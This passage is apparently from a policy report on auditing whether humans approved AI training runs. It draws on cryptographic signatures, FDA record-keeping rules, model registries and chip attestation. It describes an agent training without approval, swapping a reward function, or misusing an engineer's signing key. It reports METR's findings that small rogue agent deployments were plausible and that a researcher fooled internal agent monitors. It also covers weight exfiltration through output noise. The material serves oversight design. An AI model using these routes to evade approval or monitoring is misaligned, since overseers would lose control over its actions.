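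Existing schemes already derive seeds in this way, but for other purposes. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from hashes of the training data, so that a company cannot easily invent a second dataset to explain the same weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also takes its randomness from the data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives the seed from the latest block of a blockchain and the trainer's identity. Nobody can predict that block, so a model trained in advance fails the check.

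Choi and colleagues also let the trainer add a 32-bit number of their choice, to allow several experiments on the same data. An approval scheme should omit this number, because otherwise a single signature would cover about four billion seeds.

### What the seed does not exclude

The seed does not rule out earlier runs. The agent could train the model without approval, see that it works, and then ask the engineer to approve a second run. The second run would pass every check, even though the company had already made the improvement and perhaps used it. Training twice doubles the computing cost, which may deter a company from doing this for its largest runs but not for small ones.

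The agent could cheat more easily by training the improved model without approval, then listing the result as the starting checkpoint for a short approved run that changes almost nothing. Choi and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the trainer chooses initial weights close to the intended final ones, and they prevent it by requiring random initial weights. The Tuesday run can't meet that requirement because it improves an existing model. The verifier would have to trace each starting checkpoint to the approved run that produced it, all the way back to a run that began from random weights.

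The approval may also be too vague. If the configuration file says only "load the newest reward function from the shared folder", the engineer has approved whatever is in the folder when the run starts. The file's hash would still match after the agent replaced the reward function. To prevent this, the approval has to include the hash of everything the program loads. The seed does not ensure that the company uses the approved code either, because the agent could restart the crashed run with the same seed and a changed reward function.

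A more technical difficulty is that the Tuesday run uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, since the data are not known in advance. The seed could at least determine the order of the coding tasks. But their experiments used language models trained on fixed text, and it's unclear whether a checkpoint from reinforcement learning would show the order of the tasks as clearly.

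### Who used the key?

Even a perfect proof that approval came first doesn't show who used the engineer's key or whether she read the form. Kainan and Hershman add that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true or complete.

If an approver keeps her private key in a file on her computer, an agent with access to the computer can copy it. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce the damage from a stolen key, but an agent working inside her logged-in session could presumably obtain a new one. Keeping the key in a small device that signs only when someone presses a button is safer, because an agent on the network cannot press the button. But such devices often can't display what they are signing, so an agent that controls her screen could show her one form while sending the device the hash of another. She might also leave the device with a colleague during a vacation. Legal rules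 for electronic signatures can forbid that, but the colleague's signature would look the same as hers.

Timestamps help a little after a signing key is stolen. Bayer and colleagues explain that a signature timestamped before the key leaked remains good evidence, because only the rightful owner could have made it then. But this requires knowing when the key leaked, which may be hard to establish if an agent has been using the engineer's computer for months.

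Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company add the hash of every document it creates to a daily log and timestamp the log each evening. Anyone could later find out whether someone had destroyed a document. An AI company could log every proposal this way, including those its engineers refused, before it knew which ones would become embarrassing. But the log would not show that it included every proposal, and Crosby and Wallach list unlogged activity by insiders among the threats to a logging system.

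Cryptography also cannot prevent insiders from agreeing to sign whatever they like. An engineer and a manager who want to avoid delays could sign 50 forms on Monday morning for whatever the agents propose that week, and every approval would still come before its run. Requiring each form to include the code's exact hash would make this harder, because the code would have to exist first. Koch also recommends that approvals expire and that software check them again immediately before acting on them. The insiders could still sign each new form within seconds. Some proposals would therefore require several separate parties to sign before a large run could start, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no prototype exists.

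## What do drug-industry record rules teach?

An inspector can't watch a factory make every tablet, and testing a tablet usually destroys it, so patients swallow tablets that nobody has tested. Drug regulators therefore judge a batch largely from the manufacturer's records of how it made the batch and tested samples. Regulators have long dealt with employees who sign for work they did late or never did, and their rules are a ready-made model for recording the approval of AI improvements.

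American law gives these records unusual weight. Drug manufacturers must follow rules known as current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a drug legally counts as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it did not conform to CGMP. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. An AI law could similarly bar a company from using a model if it had skipped the approval procedure, without requiring the regulator to prove that the model was dangerous.

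### What Part 11 requires of a signature

The FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11, sets the conditions under which the agency will trust an electronic signature as much as a handwritten one. The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

One clause requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide what was there before. If the engineer in the Tuesday example edited her approval on Thursday, the record would keep both versions. Another clause requires software to enforce the permitted order of steps "as appropriate". For AI, that would mean a job scheduler that blocks a run until someone has signed.

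Under Part 11, every signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning is probably the most useful of these for AI. The engineer's signature at 4:05 could mean that she had read the reward function, or only that her team could spare 2,000 chips for nine days. Unless the record includes the meaning, a verifier can't tell whether she even claimed to have read the code. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures, so an engineer whose script signed for her could not easily blame the script.

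The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record "by ordinary means". Digital signatures do this well. The company must also check a person's identity before issuing a signature, and nobody else may use it. Unless the signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. But when someone signs several records in one session, only the first signing requires both components and the rest require one, so the engineer could sign 50 forms in a row and comply.

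The rule also has a gap that mattered less in 1997. Companies must set up signatures so that at least two individuals must collaborate to use someone else's. This makes sense if the likely forger is a colleague, but an AI agent with access to the engineer's computer may not need a human accomplice.

### The ALCOA principles

The FDA expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate (ALCOA). These principles correspond to some of the claims that a verifier of AI approvals has to check. An attributable approval comes from an identifiable person, and a contemporaneous one carries the actual time she gave it. Completeness is not one of the five principles, but the FDA includes it in its definition of data integrity, and the longer ALCOA+ adds it. None of the five covers how carefully the approver reviewed the step, so a record that an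 engineer signed at 4:05 would be accurate even if she hadn't read what she signed.

Legibility is hard to achieve for AI records because nobody can read a hash or a file of weights. The FDA has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Some laboratory instruments produce a spectrum that a chemist can reprocess, and the FDA doesn't accept a printout in its place, partly because a printout that doesn't show the full spectrum may leave out contaminants. The agent's summary of its small trial is much like that printout, so the engineer would need the trial's actual outputs in a form she could search.

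The FDA guidance also recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered forms that the company's quality unit issues and later counts, so that missing records are easy to notice. An AI company's scheduler could similarly number every job, and the company would have to account for every number, including those of crashed and canceled jobs. This would expose a deleted entry, but not a run on chips that the scheduler doesn't control.

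FDA inspectors can also look beyond the official forms. They may review an email that authorizes the release of a batch, and they routinely ask for shipping records and other documents that help them reconstruct what happened. An inspector at an AI company could do the same with chat messages and bills from cloud providers.

### Europe's stricter draft

The European Union's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its manufacturing guidelines. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers need only consider audit trails on the basis of risk, according to a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma, *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025). In July 2025, European regulators and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for drug inspectors, published a draft that would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. The drafting group had sorted about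 2,900 comments on it by April 2026, according to a report from an industry conference by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the European Commission a final text, so the details may still change.

Two provisions in PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* would help with the Tuesday run. A signer would have to log in again in full before signing, and an open session or a smart card or PIN alone would not be enough, so an agent that had got into the engineer's session would also need her password. If anyone changed a signed record, it would have to appear as unsigned, so the agent's fix to the reward function on the third day would cancel the approval if the record contained the code or its hash.

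People not involved in the work would review the audit trail, normally before a batch is released. Manufacturers would also have to look for unapproved changes to their systems, for example by auditing the configuration.

However, the draft requires audit trails to log "all manual user interactions", and Part 11 refers to operator entries. An agent that edits a configuration file is arguably not a manual user, and perhaps not an operator either. Unless a rule for AI companies explicitly covers agents, it could leave out most of the work.

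### How drug companies have broken the rules

The FDA wrote in 2018 that its inspectors were increasingly finding data integrity violations, which had led to warning letters, import bans and court orders. Some ways of committing these violations require very little technical skill.

When several chemists share one login, the audit trail attributes all their work to the same user. The FDA accepts shared accounts only for reading data. An inspector can discover shared logins by comparing the list of accounts with the list of staff. AI companies create the same attribution problem if they let agents work under an engineer's account.

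An employee with administrator rights may be able to delete a bad result and switch off the audit trail that would have recorded the deletion. The FDA therefore recommends giving those rights to someone who isn't responsible for the content of the records. By that standard, an agent should not administer the log of its own experiments.

A laboratory can also test different samples until one passes and report only that one, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". Some laboratories disguised this by labeling runs of real samples as instrument trials, a practice the FDA has cited in warning letters. The evidence is likely to be in the metadata, since an instrument can log the user and time of every run, including runs missing from the report. The FDA expects the audit trail to include even aborted runs.

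AI researchers routinely repeat trials for good reasons, so banning the practice would be silly. But if the agent tried its reward function on a small model 40 times and put only the best result in its summary, the engineer should know about the other 39 runs.

False dates were central to the case against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) reports that Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims.

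Ranbaxy admitted making false statements to the FDA about its stability tests. In these tests, a laboratory stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and examines them at intervals to see how long the drug lasts. According to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, Ranbaxy ran some of the tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and ran others within days of each other when they should have been months apart. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* adds that samples sat in a refrigerator for unknown periods, which the company did not disclose to the FDA. Drugs generally keep better in the cold, so the delay may have harmed the samples less than the required storage conditions would have.

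The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factories in 2006 and 2008, and it also had help from a company executive, Dinesh Thakur. Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013) recounts that Thakur's boss had ordered him to investigate the company's testing practices for every drug, market and production line, which gave him a complete view that few inspectors ever get. Thakur became the whistleblower in the case and was entitled to $48.6 million of the settlement, according to Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US*. An outside timestamp on each result could have exposed the late tests, but the FDA needed a person to report the refrigerator.

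Before the guilty plea, the US government had obtained a consent decree, a court order that covered Ranbaxy's plants in India and the United States. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, reported that the decree required regular outside audits and an Office of Data Reliability to review data before the company submitted them. The FDA could demand this of a foreign company because Ranbaxy wanted to sell drugs in America. A state whose market matters less to an AI company would have less leverage over it.

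### A possible approval record for an AI model

An approval record on the drug industry's model might look like this for the Tuesday run:

| Field | Entry for the Tuesday run | Drug-industry precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | The next number in an unbroken series that the launch software issues | Numbered forms that the quality unit counts |
| Proposed change | A reward function that gives partial credit for each test passed, in plain words and in code | Legible records |
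| Proposer | The agent's own account and model version, and the employee responsible for it | Attributable entries, no shared logins |
| Exact materials | Hashes of the code, coding tasks, configuration and starting checkpoint | A link between signature and record |
| Limits | 2,000 chips for at most ten days, and a date when the approval expires | Controlled process settings |
| Evidence | Every trial, including failures, and who or what summarized them | Complete data, with failed tests kept |
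| Examination | The files that the engineer opened, the checks she ran and any objections she raised | Review by a second person |
| Signature | Her full name, 4:05 p.m., and "I have read the reward function and approve this run" | Name, time and meaning |
| Later changes | The fix on the third day, with old and new code, the reason, and a new signature | Audit trail, changed records appear unsigned |
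| Result | Both job numbers, the final checkpoint's hash, the test scores and the decision to use the model | Review before release |

The company should open a record when the agent makes a proposal, so that the files include rejected proposals. Software outside the agent's control should fill in as many fields as possible. The engineer's account of what she examined is the weakest entry, because she could write that she read everything even if she hadn't.

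### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug batch has a number, a beginning and an end, and the quality unit must evaluate its data before release. AI development doesn't divide naturally into batches, as the change to an agent's standard instructions showed. Companies would have to define them, for example by treating each large training run as a batch. Letting the company's agents use the new model is the closest equivalent to releasing a batch. A second signature at that point would be useful because the reviewer would see both jobs and could ask about the code that changed between them.

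Regulators can also buy a drug from a pharmacy and test it without relying on the manufacturer's records. They know what to expect because the label states how much of each ingredient a tablet contains. A saved checkpoint is a little like a retained sample, but nobody can specify how a coding model should behave as precisely as a label specifies a tablet's contents. Even a perfect test of the model would not show who had approved it.

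Drug manufacturers show that a process works before they repeat it, so a reviewer can compare each batch with an established standard. The Tuesday proposal is for something the company has not done before, so the engineer has to judge whether it's a good idea. That takes more skill than checking that a batch followed the recipe, and it's harder to write a procedure for.

The most serious difference between drugs and AI agents is that an agent may write much of the evidence about its own work. Drug regulators have begun to face a related problem because manufacturers want to use AI. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI that accompanies the revised Annex 11, covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, models that keep learning and large language models, such as Claude, "should not be used" where they could directly affect patient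 safety, product quality or data integrity.

Many commenters opposed an outright ban, and the European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 as part of a reassessment, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft was still not final in early November. Whatever the regulators decide, drug companies can make medicines without language models, but an AI company whose research depends on these models can't exclude them.

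One requirement in the draft would transfer well to AI companies. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, it must monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. By the same reasoning, an AI company that relies on an engineer's approval would need evidence of how well that engineer reviews.

### Do the rules produce care or paperwork?

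A common objection to such rules is that employees learn to complete the form and stop thinking about the work. The FDA itself narrowed the scope of its rule, Part 11, in 2003, according to *Understanding 21 CFR Part 11*, a guide from the software company IntuitionLabs. The agency also announced that, for the time being, it would not enforce the requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, though manufacturers still had to meet the underlying CGMP rules (IntuitionLabs, *21 CFR Part 11*, 2026). This suggests that the full requirements were a heavy burden, but it doesn't show whether they made drugs safer.

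Ranbaxy's conduct partly supports the objection. Part 11 was in force throughout the period covered by the civil claims, 2003 to 2010, and it didn't stop the company from reporting false dates. But the requirement to report dates gave prosecutors a specific lie to charge, and they didn't have to prove that a patient was harmed. A signed statement that the engineer had read the reward function could serve the same purpose.

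*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case closer to human approval of AI work. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings, it noticed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave low or medium ratings to problems described without words such as "sterile". The site did packaging, and some of its problems deserved a high rating.

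This is one consultant's anecdote, but it shows how approval can fail even when people look at every item. Nobody caught the error when approving the records individually, but someone could see it by comparing the accumulated records. An engineer who approves reward functions one at a time could miss a gradual shift that would be obvious across 200 of them. AI companies should therefore have past approvals reviewed as a set from time to time, preferably by people who didn't sign them.

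Stock-option backdating fell under the two-day reporting rule, which is better evidence that record rules can work, at least against false dates. The decline doesn't show that company boards began to think harder about the grants.

Regulators don't expect records alone to be enough. The FDA warns that quality systems can break down if managers don't support them, and PIC/S accepts in its draft that reading every entry in an audit trail may not be effective. For AI approvals, this is a reason to keep the engineer's part of the form short. If the form took her an hour, she would probably ask an agent to fill it in. Software can supply the hashes, times and job numbers, while she writes a few sentences about what she checked and why she agreed.

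## Which models are running inside the company?

Auditing approvals requires a list of all the company's models, including those it has never released, because a verifier can't ask who approved a model without knowing that it exists. For example, suppose the approval record for a training run names a model the verifier has never heard of as the proposal's author. That model now designs reward functions for the company's other models. If the company trained it without approval, then the run relied on an unapproved improvement, even if an engineer properly approved the run itself.

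Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that companies already use models internally, sometimes for a long time before releasing them. They expect companies to keep some of their most capable models in-house permanently, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product.

Users, researchers and journalists soon learn a lot about a released model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders get no such information about an internal model. It may also have fewer restrictions than the public version. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models change experimental code or start training runs.

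### What a model registry contains

A model registry is a company's maintained list of its models, with their origin, approvals and current uses. The entry for the coding model that came out of the Tuesday run might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the new coding model | What a verifier can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number and the hash of the final checkpoint | Whether the servers are running this model or another one |
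| Parent model | The earlier coding model, with the hash of the starting checkpoint | Whether someone approved the models it came from |
| Training runs | Both job numbers, from before and after the crash | Which jobs produced the weights |
| Approvals | The approval of the run, the new signature for the changed code, and the decision to use the model | Who approved each step, and when |
| Permissions | May edit research code and start jobs on up to 50 chips; may not edit the registry | What the model could do without asking anyone |
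| Internal uses | Writes training code for two research teams, with the date each team began | Which later models it helped to build |
| Retirement | The date of withdrawal and the location of any remaining copies | Whether somebody could start it again |

A new model may start from one model's weights, learn from text that a second wrote, and receive its scores from a third. All three affect the result, so the entry's parent field should name all three. If an unapproved model later turns up, the verifier can then follow these links forward and find everything it helped to make.

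The company should create the entry before anyone uses the model. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies write a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, the tests it has gone through and its safeguards, before internal use and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Stix and colleagues also want rules on who may use each model, and a board and a technical team to supervise these decisions. Regulators in other industries already oversee products before they are sold. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can test-fly a new kind of aircraft, and the certificate limits the purpose of the flights and where they may take place.

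### How banks list their models

Banks have kept registries of this kind, called model inventories, for years. Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to, price investments and estimate losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing these models.

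The guidance, which the OCC (2011) published as its own bulletin, advised banks to keep information on all models in use, under development for use or recently retired. Individual departments could keep their own lists, but one party had to be responsible for a list covering the whole bank. Each entry was to describe the model's purpose, actual or expected use, and any restrictions. The guidance also suggested listing the model's inputs and components (which might include other models), the people responsible for developing and validating it, and any exceptions to the bank's policies. An AI company could use the exceptions field to record models that its staff had used before anyone approved them.

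SR 11-7 also told banks' internal auditors to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete, but didn't explain how. In practice, the inventory depended heavily on the people who owned the models. They were supposed to report new or changed models promptly, even though reporting one could lead to more review and a delay.

Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so there is little public evidence of what was missing from these inventories. There is more about the Federal Reserve, whose inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2022) examined two groups of models that the Fed uses to supervise banks. Many were in use without the required review and validation, partly because the committee responsible lacked resources. The inspector general also saw a need for a comprehensive inventory of the Fed's most important supervisory models, which the Fed apparently didn't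 have, although it had advised banks to keep a full list of their own models eleven years earlier.

On April 17, 2026, the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with much looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice", but drops the mention of recently retired models and the advice that internal auditors check for completeness. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

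The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are novel and changing rapidly. A bank that follows it would list its loan-scoring formula but would not need to list Claude. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use such systems.

Bank regulators now describe keeping a list of all models as normal, which suggests that a large organization can do it. This is much weaker evidence that such lists are complete. The comparison is also limited because a loan-scoring formula doesn't help build its replacement, as an AI model could.

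### What counts as one model?

Under SR 11-7, any variation of a model that warranted separate validation counted as a separate model, cross-referenced to the others. An AI company could similarly make a separate entry for any version that warrants separate approval, but someone would have to decide which versions do.

Checkpoints are the most numerous case. If the Tuesday run saved one every hour, it would produce 216 in nine days. Separate entries for all of them would make the registry very hard to read. It would be better to have one entry for the run, to which software adds the hash of each checkpoint. A checkpoint would then get its own entry when anything other than its own training run or a routine test uses it, for example when:

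- people or agents start giving it work;
- another training run starts from it;
- it generates training data or scores another model's answers.

Kwon and Casper discuss a similar option for regulators, in which obligations depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work. They warn that regulators would struggle to check companies' reports about this. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it may not match the risk closely. For example, a checkpoint that ran for only an afternoon could do a lot of damage if its task was to rewrite the training code.

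Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, creates a different problem. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. Each change may look too small to report, yet by March the system may be much more capable. Suppose the company requires a new approval whenever a model's test score rises by two points, and fine-tuning raises it by 0.2 points a night. Staff will have to ask for approval after ten nights if they compare each version with the last approved one, but never if they compare it with the previous night's. The company could also require a new approval every month regardless of the score, since tests miss some kinds of improvement.

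One model can also become several. If five teams each fine-tune the same coding model for their own work, the five versions need separate entries to have different permissions. These versions are easy to overlook because a team can store its changes as a small file of extra weights, which the server combines with the shared model at load time.

Hashes also aren't enough to decide what counts as one model. A company may store weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may hardly change the model's behavior. The registry could treat such a copy as the same model with two hashes, if someone had tested it. New prompts or tools can improve a model without changing its hash, so each entry should also point to the approved prompts and tools. Stix and colleagues likewise count prompts and searchable databases as part of an AI system.

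### Do current laws require a registry?

The main laws and codes on advanced AI cover internal use to some extent, but none requires a company to list its internal models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they review risks before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could argue that a model used by one research team doesn't qualify. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes this provision to growing concern about systems that evade their safety controls.

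SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries don't have to name the company's models. But an earlier California law requires the state's technology department to list all high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose to use.

New York's law has very similar provisions on internal use, but the state must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by then, and registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

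Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company has to register its name, addresses, major owners and three people to contact, but not its models. The responsible office can also require other information in the registration statement, so it could presumably ask for a list of internal models without a new law.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place that model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Signatories must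 update a model's report when the model's capabilities change materially, but they largely decide for themselves which changes are material.

It's also uncertain how far the AI Act applies inside a company. The Act covers systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use", and Stix et al. and Kwon and Casper both think this could include internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

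A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers. Kwon and Casper point out that an official has to know a company has a powerful model before asking for it, and can't find that out when the model is internal. Requiring developers to report new registry entries would help, but only if the registry is complete.

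### Finding models that are not on the list

To test whether a registry is complete, a verifier starts from other records and looks for models that the registry doesn't list, much as they can start from the scheduler's jobs and look for missing approvals. Four kinds of record are useful for this.

Serving logs come from the software that loads a model's weights onto chips and passes requests to it. If the software logs the hash of every set of weights it loads, a verifier can check that each hash appears in the registry. The logs need hashes as well as names because a name such as "coding-latest" may refer to a different checkpoint every week. The logs won't include a model that an agent loads inside an ordinary experiment, outside the serving system.

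A storage scan can find models that nobody is running. Large models are hard to overlook, since a trillion weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. The scan will miss deleted models and files in accounts the company didn't disclose, and it may miss the small files that hold fine-tuned variants.

Access permissions show which people and agents may use each model. If a group of agents has permission to call a model that isn't in the registry, the verifier has found a gap in the registry. This check works poorly if agents run under their users' accounts.

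Compute bills can reveal chips that the other records leave out, such as those on a separate cloud account. If the company paid for 10 million chip-hours and its registered models and known experiments account for 8 million, someone has to explain the other 2 million. A bill won't identify which models ran, though, and a small model's usage could easily go unnoticed in the total.

Two of these searches together can give a rough idea of how many models both have missed. Let a be the number of models that the first search finds, b the number that the second finds, and m the number that both find. If the searches are independent, the total number of models is approximately

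N = ab/m

Suppose a storage scan finds 400 models, the serving logs show 300, and 240 appear in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. The two searches together found 460, so about 40 are probably still missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish. But someone may be hiding models, and a person who keeps a model out of the logs is likely to keep it out of the scan too. The true number would then be higher than the estimate.

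METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some evidence on whether a company could find hidden AI activity in its own systems. It summarizes the findings of METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR found that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

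If METR is right, a company that searched carefully in the spring of 2026 would have found any large group of unlisted agents but might have missed a small one. A registry that nobody compares with other records offers less protection, because METR's finding depends on someone investigating. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date.

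The law firm Akerman writes that, in the same report, METR saw no strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or mandatory human review at any of the four companies, though one gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits. The report also describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

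METR asked whether agents could hide something from their own company. A company that wants to hide a model from a regulator is in a much stronger position, because it controls the serving logs, the storage and the permissions. It has less control over the bills, at least when it rents its chips.

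## Do the records match what the chips computed?

The registry and approval log come from the company, and even if they look complete, its chips may have done something else. Evidence from the hardware could expose two kinds of discrepancy. The company may describe a declared run wrongly, for example by reporting that the Tuesday run used the approved reward function throughout when the agent had changed it on the third day. It may also fail to declare a run, for example when an agent trains a second model on idle chips.

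*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on the distinction between declared and undeclared computing. A verifier has to confirm that declared computing took place as described and followed the rules, and has to rule out undeclared computing, whether on known chips or in a hidden data center. The framework covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It considers the possibility that a company honestly declares what it did and hopes nobody notices that a required approval is missing. Hardware evidence can't reveal the missing approval by itself, but it can establish which run the approval should have covered.

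Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers:

- security features inside AI chips, which sign statements about what the chips ran;
- network taps, which copy data as it passes between chips or in and out of the building;
- analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, combined with trusted computers that repeat parts of the declared work.

Ideally each layer would be enough on its own, so that a verifier could rely on the others if one failed. Three further layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, engineers still had to build or stress-test many of the technical methods.

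### Statements signed by the chip

An attestation is a hardware device's signed statement about what software it is running. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a private key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the software the company was meant to use.

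Chipmakers already sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which runs a program in an encrypted area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) listed the lack of support for several AI chips as a limit of the technology, which matters because large training runs need many chips at once. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the encryption now also covers the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

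For the Tuesday run, software on the chips could sign a certificate linking the final checkpoint to the code, the coding tasks and the starting checkpoint. Someone could still delete the certificate of an embarrassing run, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, much as a drug factory's quality unit counts numbered forms. A harder problem is telling weights from data in a chip's memory, because a company could disguise one as the other.

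Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype for testing models, but not for training them. The company loads its encrypted model into the protected area and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs the score with hashes of the model and the test. A verifier could use the signature to confirm the test scores in an approval record. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an AI chip without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues think suitable AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

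*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a lower-overhead way to check fine-tuning. The run goes at full speed on ordinary chips while software records cryptographic commitments, which prevent the company from later changing its account of the run. The customer then picks parts of the run to repeat inside protected hardware.

The main doubt about attestation is whether the chip's owner can fake it. Confidential computing mostly protects cloud customers from the company that runs the servers, which has a reputation to lose. A government that wanted to hide a training run could take chips apart in a laboratory. Security features have failed against much weaker attackers. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers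 usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist attacks by a state as still substantial but narrowing. A foreign verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If China used attestations from Nvidia's chips to check an American company, it would have to trust Nvidia, which is also American.

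### Taps on the cables

Network taps don't depend on the security of the AI chips, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centers. Taps between individual chips would capture the most information, but data there moves at terabytes per second through proprietary connections that are hard to modify. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. The verifier would then have to work out whether the declared program alone had produced the sampled traffic, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

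*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the links between a data center and the outside world. A device would hash the content of all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The company would keep the original data and, on request, present it in a secure facility, where the verifier could check it against the hashes and the declared work. Splitters that divide the light in an optical fiber would give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors, which could suit rival states. The verifier could check a random sample of the traffic, with the same odds as when sampling approvals.

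So far the design exists only on paper and in a software simulation. It could also leak data, because information can be hidden in the small random variations in an AI model's output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in less than three days.

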